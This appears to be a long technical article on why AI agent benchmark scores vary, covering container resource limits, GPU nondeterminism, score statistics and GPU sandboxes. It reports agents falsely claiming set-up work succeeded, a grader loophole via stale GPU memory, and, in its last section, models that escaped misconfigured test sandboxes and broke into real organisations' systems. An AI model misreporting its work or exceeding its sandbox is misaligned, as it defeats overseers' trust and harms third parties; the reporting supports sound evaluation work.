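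Repeated attempts make this worse. Most of the agents ran the same tests several times in a row, and in one case earlier attempts were still using 502 MB of memory. A limit that is high enough for the first run may therefore be too low for the fifth.

Reserving enough resources for every container's peak limits how many containers a server can run at once. A server with 128 GB of memory can hold 32 containers if each reserves 4 GB. If each reserves 1 GB and may use up to 4 GB, the server can accept 128, but it will run short if many of them peak together. Kubernetes may then remove containers that are using more than they reserved. Other containers on the server can therefore affect whether a run finishes, so the number of simultaneous runs is part of the test conditions too.

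### The experiment

Anthropic noticed the problem when its scores didn't match Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard. As many as 6 percent of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The leaderboard used a different sandbox provider, which let containers briefly exceed their resource allocation.

Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the resources. At the strictest setting (1×), each task's recommended resources were both the guaranteed amount and the maximum. The most generous setting had no maximum. The table shows three of the six settings.

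| Maximum resources | Infrastructure failures | Success rate compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× the recommendation | 5.8% | |
| 3× the recommendation | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

In one pass through the 89 tasks, the strict setting would lose about five runs, and the setting without limits would lose one run every two passes. The drop in failures when limits are raised from 1× to 3× is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The change in success over the same range is much less certain, because a gap at least that large would appear about 40 percent of the time if the limits made no difference.

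Anthropic explains the small gain by saying that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, because the agent had hit the memory limit while exploring an approach that wasn't leading to a solution. Going from 3× to no limit cut infrastructure failures by another 1.6 points but raised success by almost 4, so even if every rescued run had succeeded, more than 2 points would have to come from runs that didn't count as infrastructure failures at 3×. Some of these agents may have had a single command killed and then given up on an approach that would have worked. More processing power may also have helped agents finish in time. Anthropic doesn't report the effects of memory and processors separately.

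The experiment shows that removing the limits raised this model's score, but the evidence for a turning point at 3× is weaker. A gain of 2 points with p = 0.40 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the true change between 1× and 3× could plausibly range from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. With the same standard error, the further gain of 4 points would have a p-value of about 0.09, so the experiment doesn't show precisely where the extra resources began to help.

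Anthropic also varied memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with 10 attempts at each. The score rose steadily with memory but was only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. Anthropic expected a smaller effect than on Terminal-Bench because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources. It gives no p-value for this result. If the runs varied as much as those that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of the difference would be between 0.5 and 1.2 points, so the gain could be clearly real or partly chance.

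### How a limit favours one strategy

The task `bn-fit-modify` asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a model of how several variables influence one another's probabilities. Some AI models start by installing standard Python data-science libraries, including pandas, networkx and scikit-learn. This works with generous resource limits, but with tight limits the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

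Suppose model A installs the libraries and solves the task in 90 percent of attempts when it has enough memory, while model B writes the mathematics itself and succeeds in 70 percent of attempts under either a generous or a tight memory limit. Model A leads by 20 points under the generous limit, but under the tight limit its installation always fails and model B leads by 70 points.

The first result would matter more to a research group with large servers, and the second to a company that plans to run agents on small machines. A combined score from many such tasks is hard to interpret without knowing the resource settings.

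Agents might also choose differently if they know the limits. The prompt in *AOS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on managing workloads, tells the agent that its container has four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Terminal-Bench has told agents how much time they have since version 3.0. Anthropic didn't test whether telling agents their limits changes the effect of a memory limit.

### A floor and a ceiling

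Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount and a higher maximum for each task. For the example task above, with a maximum of three times the recommendation, the Kubernetes settings would be:

```
resources:
  requests: {cpu: 1, memory: 2Gi}
  limits: {cpu: 3, memory: 6Gi}
```

To choose a resource ceiling, testers run the benchmark at both the floor and a proposed ceiling. The ceiling should prevent most crashes while the two scores stay within noise of each other. Anthropic considers a 3× ceiling reasonable for Terminal-Bench 2.0 because it removed about two-thirds of infrastructure failures without a statistically significant change in the score. Other benchmarks may need a different multiple, so testers should publish the one they used.

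The weakness of this rule is that a ceiling passes more easily when a team makes fewer runs, because the results are noisier. A team could instead decide beforehand how large a difference it will tolerate. But measuring the difference to within 2 points either way, with 95 percent confidence, could take up to about 4,800 runs at each setting, or 54 passes through the 89 tasks. Few teams have the budget for that many runs at every candidate ceiling.

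The rule also assumes that the recommended resources are adequate. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, released in May 2026, corrected 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Eight of those had too few resources for either the reference solution or a valid solution found by a leading model to finish reliably. On such tasks, removing the limits raises scores partly by correcting a fault in the benchmark. This may explain some of the 6-point gain in Anthropic's experiment, but Anthropic doesn't break the gain down by task.

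### Why a small lead may mean little

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points unless the resource settings are known and match. In its experiment, scores varied by just under 2 points across the moderate settings, and it says ordinary statistical uncertainty accounts for another 1 to 2 points. Scores differed by 6 points between the extremes of the resource range.

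On Terminal-Bench 3.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4 percent and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 33.8 percent. If two labs had produced these scores on their own clusters, a difference in memory limits could easily account for the gap. Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 12.7 points, about twice the largest effect of resource limits that Anthropic measured.

The 3-point threshold may be too low for typical leaderboard runs. With five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two scores can be as high as 3.4 points. A 3-point lead could therefore be due to chance even if both models ran on identical machines, because their outputs vary between runs.

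Time limits also make scores vary. If each command takes 10 seconds and each model reply takes 20, an agent can take 60 steps in 30 minutes. If heavy traffic slows the replies to 30 seconds, it can take only 45. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day and suspects such delays, but it didn't measure the effect. It suggests running public benchmarks at several times of day and on several days. A model provider can also reserve hardware for its own evaluations, which outside testers usually can't do.

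In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted what appeared to be the best Terminal-Bench score so far. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the company had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks allowed five. The change increased the time for 75 tasks, reduced it for three and left two unchanged. The maintainers replaced the score with a footnote. OpenBlock resubmitted with the correct limits, and its agent took first place again. The maintainers believed that the company had acted in good faith, but they later listed the altered limits among their examples of cheating.

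### Has anyone repeated the result?

The experiment comes from one company and mainly concerns its own models. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several Claude models but varied in size. The company says models from other developers seem to follow the same pattern, but it hasn't tested them rigorously.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon's cloud division, partially replicated Anthropic's experiment in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They ran 13 closed models from several companies on Terminal-Bench 2, with and without the benchmark's memory and time limits. Each model attempted every task five times, for 445 runs per model in each setting. Removing the limits raised success rates by roughly 5 to 10 percent, apparently in percentage points.

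This supports the general conclusion that resource limits affect scores, and extends it beyond Claude. But the researchers removed the two limits together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from memory. They also tested no settings in between, so the result isn't evidence for or against a turning point at 3×.

Gupta and colleagues also found that most providers report Terminal-Bench 2 scores with the resource limits enforced, but the published scores for the Qwen models come from runs without them. Comparing these scores directly gives Qwen an advantage of perhaps 5 to 10 points.

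Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's approach. For version 4.0, it ran the tasks with generous resources and then chose settings that didn't affect the final results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's post, also ran the calibration, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Anthropic compared its proposed maximum with the strict recommendation and wanted to preserve some pressure to use resources efficiently. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 procedure instead compares the benchmark's settings with generous ones and is meant to remove that pressure. By the newer standard, 3× would probably have been too low for version 2.0, since the model scored almost 4 points higher without limits than at 3×. Two teams could therefore both say they had calibrated their resources and end up with tests of different difficulty.

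The maintainers treat a change in resources as a new test. They raise the first digit of the version number, and everyone has to run the benchmark again. When they correct a grading script, they raise the second digit, and testers can regrade their saved results.

### What benchmark operators disclose

Some recent benchmarks publish detailed settings. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests agents on making programs faster, *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tests memory systems for coding agents, and *SkillsBench* (2026) measures whether written guides help agents. The table lists some of what they and AOS-Bench report.

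| Benchmark | Processors and memory per run | Other published details |
|---|---|---|
| *Accelerate Bench* | 4 or 8 cores, 4–32 GiB | Exact processor model; eight-hour limit |
| *MemDev-Bench* | 1 processor, 4 GB | 10 GB of storage; 50 minutes for the agent |
| *SkillsBench* | 1–4 cores, 2–10 GB | 256 runs at the same time |
| *AOS-Bench* | 4 processors, 8 GiB | Memory limit recorded but not enforced |

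The AOS-Bench entry shows why the resource amounts alone aren't enough. An agent there can use more than 8 GiB and keep running, whereas a Kubernetes container that strictly enforces the same figure could stop.

*Accelerate Bench* excludes runs that infrastructure problems interrupted but scores runs in which the agent used up its memory. The fault quarantine rule that Pu and colleagues use in training is similar.

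Some operators disclose less. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs Terminal-Bench for its index of coding agents. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives the number of attempts, the benchmark versions and the rule that a run over the time limit scores zero. It mentions "revised compute and time budgets" in describing the move to Terminal-Bench 4.0, but gives no figures for processors, memory or simultaneous runs. Readers can look up the recommended resources in the task files, but not how the sandbox provider enforced them.

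Harbor leaves that choice to the tester. Harbor's *Managing Resources* lists five policies, which testers can set separately for processors and memory:

| Policy | What Harbor asks the sandbox provider to do |
|---|---|
| `request` | Reserve the amount, without a maximum |
| `limit` | Enforce the amount as a maximum, without reserving it |
| `guarantee` | Reserve the amount and enforce it as a maximum |
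| `ignore` | Nothing; Harbor doesn't pass on the amount |
| `auto` | Use the provider's default method |

The `guarantee` policy recreates the strict setting in Anthropic's experiment. Under `auto`, the same task file can have a hard memory limit with one provider and none with another. The task format also allows only one figure for each resource, so a benchmark's author can't specify both a 2 GB floor and a 6 GB ceiling. Testers can replace the figure when they start a run, which gives them another setting to report.

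Changing the harness can remove a limit. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes a package that runs Harbor tasks in Inspect. The package applies the processor and memory values from the task file but not the agent's time limit. An agent that would run out of time in Harbor could keep working in Inspect unless the tester sets a limit there.

A useful disclosure would list the guaranteed and maximum resource amounts, the time limit, the number of simultaneous runs, the sandbox provider and the enforcement policy. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also recommends recording each run's memory use, processor time and reason for ending. With those records, another team could check whether a low score came from wrong answers or from agents that repeatedly hit a limit.

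## GPUs: hardware state and outputs that vary between runs

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of calculations at once. Large language models run on GPUs or similar chips, usually on a provider's servers outside the sandbox. Some tasks also need a GPU inside the sandbox, such as when an agent has to train a small model. The GPUs that run the language model can change the agent's replies even when every file in the sandbox stays the same. A GPU inside the sandbox can stop a correct program from running or change its speed.

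### Why the order of additions matters

Computers do most of a model's arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, they affect the result:

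$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \to 1000 + 4 \to 1000$$

$$1000 + (4 + 4) \to 1000 + 8 \to 1010$$

GPUs keep more digits but round in the same way. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different results.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token and ends with a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. At temperature 0, the software picks the token with the highest logit. Rounding differences between runs are tiny, so the software usually picks the same token every time. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one it picks. The rest of the reply may then differ, because each token depends on the ones before it.

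### How other people's requests change the order

An inference server, the program that runs a model, usually handles several requests together in a batch to use the GPU more efficiently. Suppose each request needs the sum of 1,000 numbers and the GPU has 100 cores. With 200 requests, every core can calculate complete sums, from first number to last. With one request, that method would leave 99 cores idle, so the software may split the 1,000 numbers among several cores and add the subtotals. The same request can therefore have its numbers added in a different order depending on the size of the batch.

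Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model server's replies vary between runs mainly because its batches change with the number of people using it, which users can't control. The calculations that generate text normally combine their subtotals in a set order, so a server that processed exactly the same batches would give the same replies. The lab disputes the common explanation that replies vary mainly because GPU cores finish at unpredictable moments, so numbers arrive in an unpredictable order. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was the same every time.

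The server also makes other choices that depend on its load. It may process a long prompt all at once or in pieces. It may still have the intermediate results for the earlier part of a conversation in its KV cache, or it may have deleted them and have to recalculate them. An agent sends a longer conversation after every command, so these choices come up throughout a run.

### An experiment with 1,000 identical requests

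Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The company then replaced the GPU routines with batch-invariant ones, which do the additions for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, when the model combines information from all the earlier tokens, ordinary software might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 to use four cores, and into a different number of pieces at another time. The batch-invariant version always splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these routines, all 1,000 replies were identical.

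Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. Generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved version took 42 seconds, still 62 percent longer than the standard software. The company had not tried hard to optimise the routines. The figure of 80 replies comes from a single prompt, so other prompts could give many more or far fewer.

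### What inference software offers now

vLLM and SGLang are open-source inference servers that teams can run on their own hardware, and both now have a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode as building on Thinking Machines Lab's work. In vLLM, one setting turns the mode on:

```
VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1 vllm serve meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
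```

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta version and lists the models its developers have tested. An earlier release required NVIDIA's H100 or a newer chip, according to vLLM. The current one also supports older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel. The mode works above temperature 0 as well, provided that the request includes a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. A team can therefore get repeatable text at the temperature its product will use.

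In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how far these modes work as claimed. They varied the batch, how the prompt was split and the use of the cache. They also compared logits from generating a text token by token with those from processing the same text as a prompt. They counted a comparison as a match only if every bit of every logit was the same.

With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in all 784 comparisons. SGLang's deterministic mode also matched in all 784 with one set of attention routines, but with another set it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generating and reading. The table shows results for a second model, Gemma 3 4B, and its deterministic rows use the Triton attention routines.

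| Software | Different batches | Prompt in pieces | Generated or read | Cached or recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, standard | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

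The difference between the two models is a good reason to check vLLM's list of tested models, which includes the Llama 3.1 series but not Gemma 3. Mismatched logits don't necessarily change the text, because the same token may still have the highest logit.

Vosti, the researchers' own inference server, uses the same GPU routines and settings at every load. The researchers have formally proved, under stated assumptions, that its logits depend only on the text of the request. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and the standard versions of vLLM and SGLang.

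### What testers can and cannot control

Someone testing a hosted model can set the temperature and perhaps a seed, but the provider chooses the GPUs, inference software and batches, and other customers' traffic affects the size of each batch. Providers also have a reason not to offer deterministic replies to everyone. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request for a deterministic reply forced the whole batch to use slower routines, and throughput fell by 56 percent. *LLM-42* suggests this slowdown may be why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

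Testers of hosted models can still make fair comparisons. For example, to check whether a rebuilt sandbox has changed the scores, they can alternate runs between the old and new sandboxes instead of testing one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Changes in the provider's load or software will then affect both sets of scores about equally.

A team with its own server can turn on batch invariance, or it can keep the batch size constant by processing one request at a time with the cache off, which is slow. It should also record the GPU model and the software versions. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a calculation that is repeatable on one machine may give a different result with another GPU or another version of PyTorch, the library many models run on.

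Even with deterministic inference, an agent's runs can differ because the commands it executes can return different output each time. A project's tests might end with "4 passed in 0.32s" in one run and "4 passed in 0.35s" in the next. The model then receives a different prompt and may choose a different command. Process IDs, dates and the order of files in a listing can have the same effect.

Even if a team removed all these differences, it should still run each task with several seeds and record them so that it can repeat any run. Repeating one seed would give the same result every time, so the team would not learn how often the agent succeeds.

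### How much benchmark scores vary

Bjarnason and colleagues found a spread of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between passes through SWE-bench Verified, based on 60,000 attempts. They ran two of their three models on their own GPUs with vLLM and the third, Devstral 2, on a hosted service. The table gives each model's average score and standard deviation over ten passes, at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0.

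| Model and agent program | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral 2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |

At temperature 0, the standard deviation of the scores was at least as high as at the recommended temperature. Ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this doesn't show that temperature 0 makes scores less stable. But scores still varied between runs, and DeepSWE solved far fewer tasks. A team that chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore test a weaker agent without getting repeatable scores.

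Temperature 0 delayed the first difference between two attempts at the same task. For DeepSWE with nano-agent, the median position of that difference moved from token 5 to token 56, and for Qwen3-32B from token 9 to token 32. These positions are so early that the agent had probably not run a command yet, in which case the difference must have come from the model's side and not from the sandbox.

The range between the best and worst pass depends on the number of passes. Ten values from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so a standard deviation of 0.7 points corresponds to a range of about 2.2 points. More passes tend to widen the range but make the estimate of the standard deviation more accurate, so the standard deviation is the better figure to publish.

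An average score also doesn't show whether the agent solves the same tasks each time. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore recommend two further measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent solved task $i$ in $c_i$ of $m$ attempts, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = \frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

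For a task that the agent solved in 5 of 10 attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts drawn from those ten succeeded (pass@5) is 99.6 percent, and the chance that all five did (pass^5) is 0.4 percent. Averaged over all tasks, DeepSWE with R2E-Gym had a pass@5 of 52.9 percent, a pass^5 of 15.5 percent and an average score of 34.4 percent. Pass@5 suits a product that can check five answers and keep a correct one, while pass^5 suits one that has to work every time.

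Longer tasks give two runs more chances to diverge. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1. The benchmark resets the software to an identical state before each run, and *SaaS-Bench* concludes that the environment can't have caused the difference. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since a page might still load more slowly in one run than in another.

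### Two standard deviations for one score

Testers often put an error bar on a benchmark score $\bar p$ from $N$ tasks with the formula

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{N}}.$$

Suppose an agent always solves 50 percent of 500 tasks, never solves 30 percent, and solves the remaining 20 percent half the time. Its expected score is 60 percent, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points. But if the team repeats the benchmark, only the results of the 100 uncertain tasks can change. If those results are independent, the number of successes among them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$ tasks, or 1.0 point.

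The two figures answer different questions. The 1.0 point is the variation to expect when the same agent attempts the same 500 tasks again. The 2.2 points also include the luck of which tasks ended up in the benchmark, and describe the variation to expect with 500 new tasks of the same kind. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving task $i$, the usual formula splits into these two parts:

$$\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{N} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{repeated runs}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{choice of tasks}}$$

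In the example, repeated runs contribute a standard deviation of 1.0 points and the choice of tasks contributes 1.95, for a total of about 2.2 ($1.0^2 + 1.95^2 \approx 2.2^2$). Averaging ten passes reduces the contribution from repeated runs to 0.3 points but leaves the contribution from the choice of tasks unchanged, so the total falls only to 2.0. A team that wants to draw conclusions about programming tasks in general therefore gains more from adding tasks than from adding passes. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, but SWE-bench takes all its tasks from 12 projects, and an agent that struggles with one Django task may struggle with others.

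A team that wants to know whether a new sandbox has changed the scores needs the smaller figure, because it runs the same tasks in both sandboxes. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of passes per side from the standard deviation $\sigma$ and the difference $\Delta$ that the team wants to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, this is

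$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the team needs 4 passes per side to detect a two-point difference and 16 to detect a one-point difference. If it mistakenly used a standard deviation of 2.2 points, it would plan 19 passes per side for the two-point difference.

A standard deviation calculated from a few total scores can be misleading. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six passes of an early coding agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The scores had a standard deviation of only 0.49 points, which the paper describes as relatively low variance. The results for individual tasks give a second estimate. The variance of the total score depends on the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the agent's chance of solving task $i$, and this average equals pass@2 minus pass@1. Pass@2 was 23.89 percent and pass@1 was 17.94 percent,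 which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If that is correct, six scores so close together would occur only about 2 percent of the time, so the agent was probably less consistent than the six totals suggested.

### Why an image cannot contain the GPU driver

A GPU driver is the software that lets an operating system control the GPU. Part of it runs inside the kernel, and a container uses the host's kernel, so a container image can't bring its own driver. When a container with a GPU starts, the container software normally adds the driver libraries that match the host's driver. If an administrator upgrades the host's driver, the container gets the new version, but its image digest stays the same.

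| Part | Where it comes from | Does the image's digest identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU model | Host | No |
| Driver | Host | No |
| CUDA libraries, NVIDIA's software for GPU calculations | Image | Yes |
| PyTorch | Image | Yes |
| Compiled extensions | Image | Yes |

All five parts have to be compatible. A version of PyTorch can't use the GPU if it needs a newer driver than the host has, and an extension compiled for one kind of GPU may not run on another. An image that works on one server can therefore fail on another.

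A virtual machine has its own kernel, so its image can include a GPU driver if the host gives it control of a whole GPU. This fixes the driver version, but nothing else can use that GPU at the same time, and the host still needs the right GPU model.

### A visible GPU and working code

Many set-up scripts end by checking whether PyTorch can find a GPU. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how reliable this check is. The benchmark gives agents the code of 44 AI research projects and a container with two NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPUs and the host's driver, version 550.163.01, but without PyTorch or similar libraries. The agents must install everything each project needs, and hidden tests then try to run the project's own training or inference program.

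| Test | Projects it applied to | Success rate of the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs on the processor alone | 29 | 51.7–58.6% |
| PyTorch can access the GPU | 44 | 79.5–93.2% |
| The program runs on one GPU | 43 | 41.9–48.8% |
| The program runs on several GPUs | 32 | 34.4–37.5% |

The GPU was visible in most of the environments, but fewer than half could run the project's code on it. Many programs also failed to run on the CPU alone, so GPU problems don't explain all of this gap. Some environments lacked ordinary packages, such as a tool for recording training results. Others lacked extensions that must be compiled for the installed versions of PyTorch and CUDA.

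In Sapiens, a project from Meta's research group, two agents installed the image-processing library mmcv, and Python could import it. But the training program stopped immediately because mmcv's compiled GPU routines were missing. The agents had spent 10 to 12 minutes and installed more than 11 GB of software.

The agents' own reports were often wrong as well. Three of the four made between 16 and 20 false claims each across the 44 projects, mostly that something worked when it didn't. OpenAI's Codex made only four, partly because it often left fields empty when it was unsure. The experiment used models from 2025, such as GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better. The difference between the tests still matters for GPU sandboxes, so a check before each evaluation should run the task's real program on a small input, and the team should repeat it after every driver upgrade.

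### Assigning and sharing GPUs

A server often has several GPUs, and the sandbox's specification has to say which of them a container can use. In Docker Compose, a team can name a particular card by its identifier:

```
services:
  default:
    image: trainer@sha256:<digest>
    deploy:
      resources:
        reservations:
          devices:
            - driver: nvidia
              device_ids: ["GPU-<identifier>"]
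              capabilities: [gpu]
```

If the file requests only a number of GPUs, a container may get a card with 80 GB of memory on one server and 24 GB on another. A training program that fits on the larger card may crash on the smaller one. In a big cluster, specifying the GPU model is more practical than specifying the individual card.

Several containers can also share a GPU. DeepSeek's DSec offers a shared mode for light work and an exclusive mode that reserves a GPU for one container. Huang and colleagues recommend the exclusive mode for performance-sensitive tasks, such as measuring the speed of a GPU routine. In shared mode, another container's calculations can slow the routine down and lower the agent's score.

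Sharing a GPU can also cause memory failures. A container's memory limit normally covers the host's main memory but not the GPU's. If one program takes 20 GB of a 24 GB card, a second program that needs 6 GB will fail, however much main memory its container has. Some data-centre GPUs can be split into partitions with separate memory, which stops one program from taking another's memory but leaves each with only part of the GPU.

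### Leftover memory and temperature

If an earlier run leaves a program running, it may still occupy GPU memory, so the next run starts with less. A harness can detect this by checking free GPU memory before each run. This check is particularly useful for containers that many tasks use in turn, such as DSec's FnCall containers, some of which have GPUs.

Old data can cause a subtler error because programs often keep GPU memory for reuse without erasing it. Suppose a grader runs the correct solution, releases the memory that holds the result, and then runs the agent's program in the same process. If the agent's program requests the same amount of memory and returns it without writing anything, it might return the correct answer. The grader can avoid this by running the agent's program first or by overwriting the memory with invalid values.

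A GPU lowers its clock rate when it gets too hot or draws too much power. If a card runs at 1.8 GHz when cool and 1.6 GHz when hot, a program limited by calculation speed takes 12.5 percent longer on the hot card. If an agent made this program 10 percent faster, it could appear to have slowed it down if the original ran while the card was cool and the new version ran after it heated up. Testers can warm up the GPU first, fix its clock rate, and alternate between the two versions. In tasks without speed measurements or time limits, normal temperature changes shouldn't affect the result.

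### Saving the state of a GPU program

CRIU, the program that Belayer uses to save Linux processes, can't save the contents of a GPU's memory without help from the driver. NVIDIA provides a tool, `cuda-checkpoint`, that prepares a program for CRIU in these steps:

1. It blocks new GPU work and waits for the current work to finish.
2. It copies the program's GPU memory into main memory.
3. It releases the GPU, after which CRIU can save the program like any other process.

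To restore the program, CRIU recreates the process, and the tool then copies the data back to a GPU.

The host needs enough free main memory for the copy. Copying 80 GB of GPU memory at 25 GB per second takes about 3 seconds, but writing it to a disk at 2 GB per second takes another 40. The new machine also needs a compatible driver and usually the same type of GPU. Programs that share GPU memory between processes are harder to save, and the first versions of the tool didn't support them. If a job uses several GPUs, all its processes have to stop at a consistent point, or some of them may wait for messages that never arrive.

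For a training task, it is often easier to have the program save its own checkpoints, which contain the model's weights, the optimizer state and the random number generator state. These checkpoints usually work on a different GPU too. But if the agent wrote the training program, it may not have included code to save them, so the harness can't depend on them.

### Belayer's study of 58 failures

Saving all of a GPU's state after a crash isn't always desirable, because part of it may be damaged. Zhou and colleagues studied this problem for inference servers when they designed Belayer, which also restores sandboxes. They searched three years of public problem reports about four inference programs, including vLLM and SGLang, and found 5,834 that might describe serious failures. From these they randomly selected 58 that described a crash or hang during use and contained enough evidence of the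 cause. They then checked which parts of the server's state each failure involved.

| Part of the state | Reports in which it was potentially reusable |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | 49 of 58 |
| The memory reserved for the KV cache, ignoring its contents | 52 of 58 |
| Both of these | 48 of 58 |
| The complete contents of the cache | 9 of 58 |
| The server process and its connection to the GPU | 1 of 58 |

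A part is "potentially reusable" if the failure report contained no evidence of damage to it, whether or not anyone had checked it. With 58 reports, the true share in which both the weights and the reserved memory are reusable could plausibly be from 71 to 90 percent. That range applies only to failures that users report publicly, which may differ from failures in general.

Belayer therefore keeps the weights and the reserved memory under separate programs that survive a server crash. A second server process waits on the same GPU. If the first fails, the second checks that the GPU works, empties the cache and takes over. It then recalculates the cache from each conversation's saved text. In the researchers' set-up with Qwen3-32B, the conventional method took about 30 seconds to detect a failure and another 38.5 to rebuild the server, and the interrupted replies took tens of seconds more.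 Belayer's replacement process was up to 42 times as fast as a complete restart.

The researchers tried to reproduce 17 of the SGLang failures and succeeded with 8. In all eight, the second process took over and, with deterministic settings, produced the same text as before the failure. With ordinary settings, the text could differ because Belayer calculates the new cache by reading the conversation, whereas the server originally calculated parts of it while generating the replies. Qin and colleagues found that standard vLLM gave identical logits for these two methods in only 53 of 384 comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. An agent might therefore choose a different command after a recovery, which would change the individual run but shouldn't favour success or failure.

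Belayer doesn't cover silent errors, in which a GPU keeps running but gives wrong results. Its check after a crash is one small calculation, which might not detect damaged weights. Damaged weights could affect every later run on that server without causing another crash. An evaluation team can reload the weights from disk and compare their hash with the original, but this loses some of the time Belayer saves.

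## The 2026 evaluation incidents: when the network was not as specified

A wrong network rule can let a test reach other people's computers. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests ran in environments from Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for all four. The environments had internet access when they should have had none.

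### What the companies disclosed

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed a different kind of failure, in which its models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a permitted internal service and reached Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for tests that had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found six runs in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It notified Irregular on July 27 and began contacting the organisations. The first two it reached had not detected the intrusions.

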